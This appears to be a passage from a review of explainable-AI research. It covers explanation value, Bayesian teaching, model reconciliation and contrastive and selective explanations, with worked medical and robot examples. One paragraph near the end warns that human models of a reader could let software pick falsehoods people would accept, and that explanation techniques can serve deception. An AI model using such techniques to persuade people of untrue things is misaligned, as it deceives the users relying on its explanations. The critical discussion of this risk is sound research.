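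In the sentiment study, by contrast, the AI was only about as accurate as the participants. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), explanations in that study improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong. These effects would largely cancel out. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased agreement with correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

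A positive behavioural value can therefore come from people following an accurate AI more often, whatever the explanation contains. Testing whether the content matters requires a control group that sees a meaningless explanation, as in Lai and Tan's experiment. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the labels in that experiment could have scored 87 percent by accepting all of them. Even the best group, which saw the label and a statement of the AI's accuracy, scored 74.6 percent.

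In Guo and colleagues' other demonstration, a language model, Qwen3-14B, took the place of human participants. It judged from another language model's output whether that model's developers had trained it on toxic comments. The explanations described the most important features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an AI model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Qwen3-14B had also written these descriptions. Three features contained nearly all the available information. Accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but it rose by 0.02 with three and 0.04 with five. The results show that the framework can be applied to such a task, but they do not measure how much the explanations would help a human auditor.

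### Explaining what people have not used

Researchers can also use complementary value to create an explanation. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, a version of SHAP based on "instance-level agent-complementary information value" (ILIV). Ordinary SHAP divides the AI's prediction among the inputs, while ILIV-SHAP divides up the amount by which that prediction could improve on what people decide without it.

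For a given patient, the method starts with an ideal decision-maker who knows only the human's decision. She then learns what the AI model would predict from some of the inputs, and the method calculates how much her expected payoff rises for patients with this prediction. It scores each input with the ordinary SHAP formula, but replaces the AI model's expected output with this gain in payoff.

In the biopsy example, suppose the AI model predicts the correct disease rate for each combination of signs, and the doctor still biopsies only patients with both signs. The two methods then give these scores.

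| Patient | AI's prediction | SHAP: scan | SHAP: PSA | ILIV-SHAP: scan | ILIV-SHAP: PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious scan, normal PSA | 0.70 | +0.42 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Suspicious scan, raised PSA | 0.90 | +0.35 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor would not biopsy the first patient, and that choice has a value of 0.5. Information about the scan would lead the ideal decision-maker to choose a biopsy, which has a value of 0.7, so the scan's score is the whole gain of 0.2. The doctor would already biopsy the second patient, and the AI's prediction cannot improve that decision, so both inputs score zero even though the ordinary SHAP chart has two long bars.

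ILIV-SHAP models people using a record of their decisions, from which it estimates what information they have already used. It does not model how a reader will react to the explanation, so testing whether a highlight leads to better decisions requires an experiment.

### The house-price experiment

Guo, Wu and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 421 people in the United States. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants could see six features of each house. The researchers rescaled two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, and called them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" to make them hard to interpret.

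One AI model, AI1, used all six features. The other, AI2, used only the four that participants could understand, so it had less to add to their judgement. The researchers added noise to AI1's inputs so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30 and 14.51 percent.

Participants saw no explanation, a table of SHAP values, or the same table with high ILIV-SHAP features highlighted. The researchers calculated the ILIV-SHAP scores from estimates that other people had made earlier without AI help. The results below show how far the average percentage error fell from the first estimate to the second, in percentage points.

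| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI1 (more to add) | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI2 (less to add) | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With AI1, the highlights reduced error by about one percentage point more than SHAP alone or no explanation did. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated each participant's 12 estimates as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. With AI2, the participants who saw highlights improved least.

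The researchers had also predicted that people would do better overall with AI1, because it had more complementary information, but the data do not clearly support this. The average improvement was 6.24 points with AI1 and 5.96 with AI2, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, people improved slightly more with AI2. AI1's additional information apparently did not help people unless highlights showed them where to look.

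The experiment had no group that saw random highlights, the control that made Lai and Tan's results so informative. But two findings count against a simple placebo effect. Highlights did not help with AI2, and people who saw them with AI1 ended up further from the AI's predictions, on average, than people who saw SHAP alone, so the larger gain with AI1 probably did not come from following the AI more closely.

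Guo, Wu and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because they built the missing information into the task. Unlike these participants, a doctor can interpret most of the inputs and may know things that the AI model does not. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends this idea by training a language model to find information that could improve on existing decisions.

### Facts outside the record and cases that never repeat

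The benchmark R(x) is an upper limit only if x includes everything the decision-maker knows. A doctor who hears about a recent urinary infection that isn't in the patient's record can beat a benchmark based on that record. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend checking for such private information by giving the ideal decision-maker the doctor's decisions along with the record. If this raises the ideal decision-maker's score, the decisions must reflect information missing from the record, and the higher score becomes the new benchmark.

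This check can miss a lot when the decision is a simple yes or no. Suppose news of the infection lowers the doctor's estimate of the risk from 45 to 10 percent. Under the payoffs used here, she will decline the biopsy at either estimate, so her decision doesn't show whether she knew about the infection.

Private information also means that the most informative explanation may not be the most useful. A warning that the AI model is unreliable for a certain type of patient reveals little about whether this patient is ill, but it may lead the doctor to give more weight to what the patient has told her. Guo and colleagues use this point against *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which argues that explanations help when people can use them to verify the AI's answer.

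Scans and texts pose a different problem because no two are identical. If every image in a dataset occurs only once, a decision-maker who knows the dataset knows the right answer for each image and gets a perfect score, which would be meaningless for new patients. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and estimate the benchmark from the groups. They choose the highest-scoring grouping that performs nearly as well on held-out cases as on the cases used to estimate the disease rates.

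The benchmark is then an upper limit for someone who sees only the groups. A radiologist who sees the full image may notice a detail lost in the grouping and do better. Guo and colleagues therefore say that experiments should show participants the simplified cases, but the people in Lai and Tan's study had read full reviews. The estimates for that study also look high. Guo and colleagues report that people's decisions without explanations were worth about 0.1 more than the baseline, or about a fifth of the theoretic value. Half of the reviews were genuine, so these rounded figures put the benchmark close to 100 percent accuracy, well above the AI's 87 percent.

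### One gap with several causes

The benchmark also depends on the utility. In the biopsy example, the doctor loses 0.04 by not biopsying patients with a suspicious scan and a normal PSA. If avoiding a biopsy were worth 0.75 instead of 0.5, her choices would be ideal. When the right payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues propose calculating the values under many scoring rules and reporting the worst case.

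Participants need to know the scoring rule too. Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline examined 35 studies that claimed to find biased decisions, and Hullman reports in a blog post about their paper that only six gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. In the others, people who looked biased may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers intended.

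Even when everyone agrees on the problem, the gap measures how much a person loses but not why. Hullman distinguishes four sources of loss, and any of them could explain the doctor's 0.04. The doctor may start with a mistaken belief about how common the disease is (prior loss), or fail to notice the suspicious area on the scan (receiver loss). She may notice it but raise her estimate of the risk too little (updating loss), or estimate the risk correctly and still choose the worse action (optimisation loss). Highlighting the suspicious area would help if she had overlooked it, but if she thinks the disease is rarer than it is, she needs to see the base rate.

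## Starting from what the person believes

A method has to represent what a doctor believes in order to choose between showing her the base rate and highlighting part of the scan. Bayesian teaching represents her beliefs about the AI, such as which inputs drive its predictions. Model reconciliation, which comes from research on robots and automated planning, represents her beliefs about the problem the AI is solving, such as which corridors are open and what the robot can do.

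### How Bayesian teaching chooses an explanation

Yang and colleagues describe Bayesian teaching in terms of four components. The target inference, θ, is what the person should conclude about the AI, which could be a single prediction or the rule behind many. The explanation, e, is whatever the person sees, such as a few training images. The learner model, P_L(θ | e), gives the probability that the person reaches θ after seeing e, and it is the human model in this method. The teacher model, P_T(e | θ), gives the probability that the method selects e:

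P_T(e | θ) = P_L(θ | e) × P(e) / Σ [ P_L(θ | e′) × P(e′) ]

The sum runs over all candidate explanations e′. P(e) is a prior, a candidate's weight before accounting for the learner, and designers often use it to favour simpler explanations. With equal priors, the method selects each explanation in proportion to how likely it is to lead the learner to the target inference. A designer can also skip the sampling and always show the highest-scoring candidate.

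Suppose the hospital's software uses PSA to recommend biopsies, while the doctor uses the scan. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the software also uses the scan and a 20 percent chance that it uses PSA. She also thinks that, whichever sign it uses, it recommends a biopsy for 90 percent of patients with that sign and 10 percent of the others. The target inference is that the software uses PSA, and the method can show her one of two earlier patients. Both had a raised PSA and a recommendation for biopsy, but patient A had a suspicious scan and patient B had a clear one.

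Patient A teaches her nothing, because that recommendation was equally likely whichever sign the software uses. Patient B's recommendation had a 90 percent chance if the software goes by PSA and a 10 percent chance if it goes by the scan. By Bayes' rule, her probability for PSA rises from 0.20 to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

| Patient shown | Her probability for PSA afterwards | Chance of selection, equal priors | Chance of selection, priors of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B |
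|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The last column shows how much the prior can matter. If the designer favours patient A because a textbook case is quicker to read, the method will select the patient who teaches her nothing more than half the time.

The selection also depends on the doctor. A colleague who already gives PSA a probability of 0.80 would stay there after seeing patient A and rise to 0.97 after patient B, so which patient she sees matters less.

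### People expect the AI to agree with them

The doctor in this example at first assumed that the software judges patients as she does. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) calls this belief projection and tests whether explanations can correct it.

The analysis covered 631 people recruited online. Each person guessed which of two categories a "robot", in fact a neural network, would choose for each of 150 photographs. In one trial the photograph showed a barn, the options were barn and flagpole, and the network had chosen flagpole. The network was right on 50 of the photographs and wrong on 100, and participants never learned whether their guesses were correct. Someone who recognised every photograph and assumed that the network did too would predict all 50 of its correct answers and none of its 100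 errors.

Some participants saw only the photograph and the category names. Others also saw example photographs from each category, saliency maps, or both. The examples were either all rated as helpful by the learner model or a mixture ranging from helpful to misleading. The table gives the percentage of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly, for the group without explanations and the group with both helpful examples and maps.

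| | No explanation (76 people) | Helpful examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Network wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| All photographs | 49.8 | 55.0 |

Without explanations, participants mostly expected the network to give the right answer. When the categories were more familiar, as rated by seven other people, participants were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors, as they would be if they were projecting their own judgement.

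The explanations made people more willing to predict an error, which improved their overall accuracy because two-thirds of the network's answers were wrong. If the network had been right 90 percent of the time and the rates in the table had stayed the same, people would have correctly predicted about 80 percent of its answers without explanations and 75 percent with them. At those rates, the explanations improve overall accuracy only if the network is wrong more than about 36 percent of the time.

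Most of the improvement on errors seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across all groups, maps made people better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct answers. People predicted better with helpful examples than with the mixture when the network was right, but the difference was not statistically significant when it was wrong. Examples reduced the influence of familiarity, so they may have weakened belief projection somewhat. However, the researchers note that their maps are mathematically equivalent to those of Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, an existing method that needs only the AI model and the image. The part of the explanation that helped most with errors was therefore in effect model-side.

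The human model used to choose examples was also a version of the AI's network. It classified each photograph by its similarity to the examples, with no initial preference for either category, so it did not represent people's expectation that the AI would agree with them. After allowing for how difficult the categories were, its ratings of the examples predicted how well people did when the network was right, but not when it was wrong, which is when someone taking advice most needs help.

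### Updating the person's picture of the problem

Earlier robot-planning software justified a plan using its own description of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) call this a soliloquy because the person watching may have a different description in mind. They write both descriptions as planning models, which list the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, along with each action's requirements, effects and cost.

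Call the robot's planning model M_R and the person's version of it M_H. The robot's plan, π, is the cheapest way to reach the goal in M_R, but may not be the cheapest in M_H. An explanation is a set of changes to M_H, all of which must agree with M_R. Write C(π, M) for the cost of the plan in a planning model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan there. The explanation E is complete if

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

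A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of changes to the person's model, M_H, that makes the robot's plan optimal in that model too. Software can find it by starting from M_H and searching through combinations of changes.

Suppose a robot is carrying supplies through a damaged building, and its supervisor is outside with a map from before the accident.

| Route | Supervisor's map | Robot's map |
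|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 minutes | Blocked by rubble |
| South corridor | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Yard | 9 minutes | 5 minutes through a collapsed wall, but the door to the yard is jammed |

The robot takes the south corridor, and the supervisor wonders why it did not take the north one. Her map differs from the robot's in three ways, but she needs to know only one of the differences to understand its choice. Once she knows that rubble blocks the north corridor, the south corridor is the fastest route on her map as well.

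This explanation will fail if she later hears about the collapsed wall, because she will then think that the yard takes 5 minutes and that the robot chose badly. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a monotonic explanation, which remains complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's planning model. The shortest one here has two items, the rubble and the jammed door.

M_H can also contain mistakes about the robot itself. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Someone who does not know this will see the tuck as a wasted step, but a single message saying that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct the mistake. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies reconciliation to tasks that have no solution. The explanation comes from a set of constraints that cannot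 all hold together, although the rest could if any one of them were dropped.

Explicable planning handles the same mismatch by changing the plan. The robot does what the person expects, or something close to it, so that no explanation is needed. In the example, it would have to use the north corridor. If clearing the rubble took 10 minutes, the trip would take 14 minutes instead of 6. If the rubble were too heavy to move, there would be no explicable plan. A planner can also compromise by choosing a somewhat slower route that needs less explanation.

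### Testing reconciliation with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on similar maps in a follow-up paper, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first of two experiments, students played the robot and marked up a teammate's outdated map to justify 12 routes. Twelve students were told only to show that the route was correct and optimal, and they mostly gave every difference between the maps. Another 10 had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

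In the second experiment, 27 people played the supervisor. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely a workable one. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points if they asked for an explanation, and they could skip a map without penalty. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, and most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

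This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers did not compare these judgements with those of people who were given no explanations. When participants saw a minimal explanation or the full list of differences, the right answer was always that the route was optimal, so someone who trusted any explained route would have scored well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the explanations would help people reject a bad plan.

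It does show how much explicable planning can raise the cost of a plan. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 changes to the person's map. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change, and explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers say this was partly because the scoring rewarded caution and partly because people do not plan perfectly. The theory assumes that a person can work out the best plan from a correct map, but these participants apparently could not always do so, or were not sure that they had.

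### When nobody knows what the person believes

The experimenters knew what was on the supervisors' maps because they had supplied the maps. Outside an experiment, a method has to estimate the person's beliefs, and the estimate can be wrong.

Suppose the supervisor has already heard about the collapsed wall, but the software's record of her map does not include it. The software sends the message about the rubble, as before. She compares 5 minutes through the yard with 6 through the south corridor and concludes that the robot took the slower route. The explanation was true, and it would have been complete if the software's record of her map had been correct.

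Bayesian teaching can fail in the same way. Take the doctor who gives only a 20 percent chance that the software goes by PSA, and suppose the method mistakes her for the colleague who gives it 80 percent. With the prior that favours patient A, it will select that patient 77 percent of the time, and her opinion will not change. Yang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate learner model leads to unreliable and confusing explanations.

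The robot could simply send all three differences, as a defender of model-side explanation might propose. That would work here, and the students in the first experiment did the same when nobody asked them to be brief. It becomes less practical as the list grows, because people can read and remember only a limited number of differences.

Another reply is to allow for several versions of what the person might believe. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes methods that reconcile the AI's planning model with a set of possible human models. If the supervisor may or may not know about the wall, the software can mention both the rubble and the jammed door, which is enough in either case. The same methods can produce one explanation for several people with different beliefs. However, the message is longer,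 and some readers will already know parts of it. The explanation also fails if the person's actual beliefs are outside the set.

A method can also assign probabilities to the possible human models. If there is a 70 percent chance that the supervisor has not heard about the wall, the short message has a 70 percent chance of being enough, and the designer can decide whether the longer one is worth the supervisor's time. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) develops a version of this approach that also applies outside planning.

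One source of these probabilities is conversation. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a method called Persona, which starts by treating every possible set of beliefs as equally likely. When the person rates her confidence in an argument, Persona shifts probability towards or away from the sets of beliefs that fit the argument. In the paper's illustration, two of eight possible sets fit, so together they start with a probability of 0.25. The person rates her confidence at 0.6. Persona converts this to 0.67, to correct for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and makes that the combined probability of the two sets. The conversion has two settings, which Persona can fit to each person.

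To test Persona, Tang and colleagues had people discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. They kept data from 184 of the 200 people they recruited. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. They report that Persona approximated people's beliefs better than earlier methods for this kind of dialogue. But participants could choose only from prepared arguments and views, which makes their beliefs much easier to estimate than a doctor's. The study also compared how accurate the estimates were, which doesn't show whether better estimates lead to better explanations or decisions.

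A person's question can reveal the relevant belief with less work. When the supervisor asks, "Why not the north corridor?", she names the foil and shows that she probably thinks the corridor is open. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with motor impairments. A user might ask why the arm cannot grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the object and the action, then checks the robot's records to see whether they include that kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the cameras have located the object, and whether an unmet requirement blocks the action. The software uses the result as its explanation and never needs a full account of what the user believes.

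The user can also disagree. If the robot reports that it cannot act because the microwave is closed, she can answer that it is open, and the software will correct the robot's record.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 prepared exchanges, running each one three times. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet requirements 79 percent of the time. The second figure rose to 92 percent when they gave the language model a glossary of the robot's odder labels, such as a product name for a kitchen cabinet. An author and a language model marked the explanations against expected answers. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so there is no evidence on whether the explanations help users.

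*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also allows corrections in both directions, on the grounds that neither the person nor the robot is likely to start with a complete picture. The version in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes an experiment with people but reports no results from one.

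Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati also describe learning directly which information makes a robot's behaviour seem reasonable to people, without representing their beliefs. They point out that such explanations may satisfy people without being true. Herman raised the same concern about scoring explanations by how users respond. The danger remains even with an accurate human model, because software can use that model to work out which falsehood a person would accept. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati discuss deception as another use of the same techniques. Model reconciliation in its original form rules out false statements about the robot's planning model by requiring every change to the person's model to agree with the robot's.

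### From robots and photographs to medical advice

That requirement makes an explanation faithful to the robot's planning model, but not necessarily true of the world. It works in the damaged building because the robot is inside and has the newer map. In the biopsy case, the doctor knows about the infection, but the software has no information about it. If the method treats the software's model as correct and updates hers to match, it could persuade her to accept a mistaken interpretation of the PSA result. The two-way versions are more promising for advised decisions because they would let her tell the software about the infection.

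Reconciliation also needs both sides to describe the problem in the same terms. A planning model consists of statements such as "rubble blocks the north corridor", and software can send them to a person one at a time. A neural network that estimates cancer risk contains no such statements. Someone would first have to translate its calculations into statements that a doctor could accept or dispute, and the translation might misrepresent them. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that many modern AI systems develop internal representations that do not translate directly into human vocabulary.

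Explicable planning works badly for giving advice. An adviser that adjusted its recommendation to what the doctor expected would tell her what she already thought, and its advice would be least useful when she was wrong.

The image experiment measured forward simulation, and its participants never saw the network's answer. A doctor who receives advice does see the answer, and Chen and colleagues argued that she still has to work out whether it is correct. Belief projection could still affect her decision. If she assumes that the software views the patient as she does, she may suppose that its 30 percent figure already accounts for the infection. An example showing that it does not might help her, but Yang, Vong and colleagues did not test anything like this.

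A small study of chest X-rays comes closer to a decision made with an AI's advice. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), eight medical experts saw examples and saliency maps chosen by Bayesian teaching for an AI that diagnosed pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They could reliably predict the AI's diagnoses, even after the analysis controlled for their own diagnoses. They also had to decide whether to certify each of the AI's diagnoses. For the six experts whom the researchers asked whether they agreed with the AI, that decision depended mainly on their answer. Being able to predict the AI apparently did not give them a separate way to judge it. Relying on agreement may not have been a mistake, because an expert who is usually right can do well by rejecting the diagnoses she disagrees with, but she could have done that without any explanation.

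## Starting from the answer or the reasons the person would give

A method can predict a doctor's answer, such as repeating the PSA test before considering a biopsy, or the reasons she would find relevant. This requires much less information about her than reconstructing her beliefs, many of which the method could get wrong. The explanation can then address the predicted answer, or play down reasons she would dismiss, without an account of how she thinks.

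### Addressing the answer the person would have given

Someone who asks why an AI recommended a biopsy often wants to know why it recommended that rather than the option she had in mind. Many methods for contrastive explanation take this alternative, called the foil, from the AI model, for instance by using its second-ranked answer. Others use a foil that the person names. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, predict the foil from other people's choices.

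Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes exercising indoors and in groups. The one-sided explanation for recommending pilates lists everything in its favour, including its gentle intensity and the indoor group classes. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

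The software produces the contrastive version in five steps.

1. An exercise scientist compares pairs of exercises for 12 characters. From these comparisons the researchers learn how much weight she gives to intensity, to each fitness goal and to each preference. The exercise with the highest weighted total counts as the right answer.
2. Twenty people recruited online each choose exercises for five characters. Their 100 choices yield a second set of weights, which is the human model.
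3. The foil is the exercise that scores highest on the human model's weights, leaving out the right answer.
4. For each consideration c, the software calculates w_c × [g_c(recommendation) − g_c(foil)], where w_c is the expert's weight and g_c measures how well an exercise suits the character in that respect.
5. GPT-4, a language model, turns the differences into prose and adds linking facts, such as that pilates lengthens the muscles.

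With invented scores, Natalie's case might look like this.

| Consideration | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Indoors, in a group | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 | +1 |

The explanation omits the two considerations on which the exercises tie.

This human model is crude. It predicted which of two exercises a person would prefer 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also describes an average person, so everyone gets the same foil. On 50 new characters, its first choice matched the expert's 60 percent of the time, although individuals found the right answer only about 30 percent of the time. When the first choice matched the expert's, the software used the human model's second choice as the foil. The foil is therefore closer to a tempting wrong answer than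 to a prediction of what a particular person would say.

### What the predicted foil added

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 people and kept 628 for the analysis. Participants answered five questions unaided, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more unaided. A simulated AI gave the right recommendation on 10 of the 14. The percentages below are adjusted for participants' performance on the first five questions.

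| Help on the 14 middle questions | Followed wrong advice | Correct on the last five questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32 |
| One-sided explanation | 58 | 39 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 54 | 41 |
| Contrastive, after the person's own answer, which served as the foil | 59 | 43 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 58 | 47 |

People who had seen predicted foils later did better unaided than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests). The gap was eight percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five, measured within the same session. All three contrastive groups also did significantly better than people who had no help, while the one-sided group did not. However, the researchers removed people who scored below 20 percent with the AI's help and did not apply this rule to the group without help, which may have enlarged the differences between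 that group and the others.

The comparison with random foils is the best test of the human model, because only the foil changes. Predicted foils led by six points, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative in this task. The comparison with one-sided explanations is harder to interpret, because for those GPT-4 received the character, the recommendation and a general list of what experts consider, but not the differences calculated from the expert's weights. People may have learned more from the contrastive explanations partly because the reasons in them were fewer or better chosen.

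Predicted foils and people's own answers did not differ significantly in how well they worked as foils. A person's real answer should be a better foil than a predicted one, but people who had already chosen the AI's recommendation got a one-sided explanation instead. People also felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised an answer they had already given.

Neither kind of contrastive explanation improved the decisions people made with the AI's help. People were right on 56 percent of questions with predicted foils, 57 percent with their own answers as foils and 58 percent with one-sided explanations, and neither contrastive group differed significantly from the one-sided group. They would have been right on 71 percent if they had accepted every recommendation. Contrastive explanations also did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right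 exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people who worked alone.

The design made those errors hard to avoid. On the four questions with wrong advice, the explanation compared the two wrong answers that the human model ranked highest, with the first as the recommendation and the second as the foil. Naming a foil also made participants more likely to choose it when they didn't follow the AI's recommendation, and they chose random foils about as often as predicted ones.

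When the doctor is deciding only whether to do a biopsy, there is just one alternative, so there is nothing to predict. Buçinca and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful when there are several options, such as when she is also considering another blood test or a second scan.

### Showing the reasons the person would accept

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) predict which parts of an explanation a reader would consider relevant. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, helped by an AI model that was right about 85 percent of test reviews. LIME identified the ten words that mattered most to each prediction, and the screen highlighted positive words in blue and negative words in red. These can include words like "this" and "to", which affect the model's output but tell a reader nothing about the film.

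The method starts with human input on ten sample reviews. People either pick the words they consider important or mark whether they agree with the words that LIME highlighted. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns from these choices to predict whether the person would find any other word relevant. When a new review arrives, the software greys out the highlighted words that the regression predicts the person would find irrelevant. These words remain visible, so the reader can still see that the AI model used them.

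In the first study, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Some saw ordinary highlights, while others saw highlights selected using their own input. Selection did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. People who picked their own words tended to do slightly worse than the rest. They supplied only 11 different words on average, mostly words of praise, compared with 52 for those who reacted to LIME's list. Their human models then greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like". Mistakes were also concentrated on two reviews, which made any general effect harder to detect.

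The second study involved 161 new people who gave no input. Lai and colleagues trained a single human model on the majority view of the earlier participants who had reacted to LIME's list, and used it for everyone. About half the participants saw the original 20 reviews, and the rest saw reviews drawn at random, again with the AI wrong half the time. These percentages are for the random reviews.

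| | Ordinary highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 74.6 | 81.8 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 44.4 | 31.5 |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6 | 95.1 |

The last row is calculated from the overall rates at which people followed the AI, 69.0 and 63.3 percent. Selection apparently helped people tell good advice from bad. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, selection would raise accuracy from about 88 to 91 percent.

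A likely reason is that the panel's knowledge of English improved the display. When the AI was wrong, only 36 percent of the ordinary highlights supported the correct answer, and greying out the rejected words raised this to 44 percent. Chen and colleagues argued that people need intuitions about the task to detect an AI's errors, and the human model added some of those intuitions to the display. Lai and colleagues doubt that the method would work if the people giving input knew little about the task.

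On the original 20 reviews, however, selection made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly negative. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes from about 80 people, and the study needs repeating with other texts.

### Separating selection from having a say

People in the first study who had given input rated the AI as more useful than the control group did, but they also found the task more demanding. In the second study, where nobody gave input, selection changed neither rating. Lai and colleagues conclude that the chance to give input made the AI seem more useful and the task more demanding. Selection increased people's sense of understanding the AI in both studies.

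This is a reasonable inference, but it relies on comparing two separate studies whose selected highlights also differed. A more direct test would be to ask some people for input and then show them ordinary highlights, so that they would have practised the task and given input without getting a selective explanation.

The two studies also give no evidence that personalising the selection improves decisions. The only improvement came from a human model of the whole panel, and Buçinca and colleagues likewise used one average human model. Both experiments give more support for taking a typical reader into account than for adapting to each individual.

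Selecting reasons that the reader would accept can also hide a fault. Suppose the cancer software gives weight to the make of scanner because, in its training data, the scans from one make came from a hospital with sicker patients. A doctor would consider the make irrelevant, so the method would play down the best evidence that the score is unreliable. Lai and colleagues describe another goal, abnormality, which favours reasons the reader would find surprising. They suggest it for engineers looking for errors, but a doctor deciding whether to trust a score may need it just as much.

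### Letting a language model find the words

In Buçinca and colleagues' system, GPT-4 turned a given list of differences into readable sentences. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, give a language model a larger role in explaining why an online product review is fake or genuine.

The researchers began by interviewing ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud while judging reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers built these cues into a prompt in which they asked ChatGPT 5.0 to classify a review, name two or three cues, and describe how a person would perceive each one and why it affected the verdict. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy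 explanation in simple language" for a shopper. They included the first answer but not the review, so that the second stage would reword reasons already chosen.

In one explanation, shoppers read that the reviewer had called the product both a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son, and that this made the story hard to believe. For six reviews, 166 people compared explanations like this with highlighted words from a different AI model, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The average ratings were 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision.

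These ratings show a clear preference, but the study cannot establish its cause because the two explanations differed in format and length and came from different AI models. The study also did not test a language model that explained its verdict without the interview findings, so it cannot isolate the contribution of the human model. Scores for satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, which suggests that people were largely expressing one overall preference. Naveed and colleagues did not measure whether anyone judged reviews more accurately. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict.

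In a conversation, the explainer can change the wording as the reader responds. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in their position paper, *Explanations as Dialogues*, that timing, tone and what people have already said affect how they understand an explanation. They support this with scenarios instead of an experiment. In one, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times because she misreads which term to isolate, and an AI tutor repeats the same correct explanation each time. A human tutor would notice the pattern and try something else.

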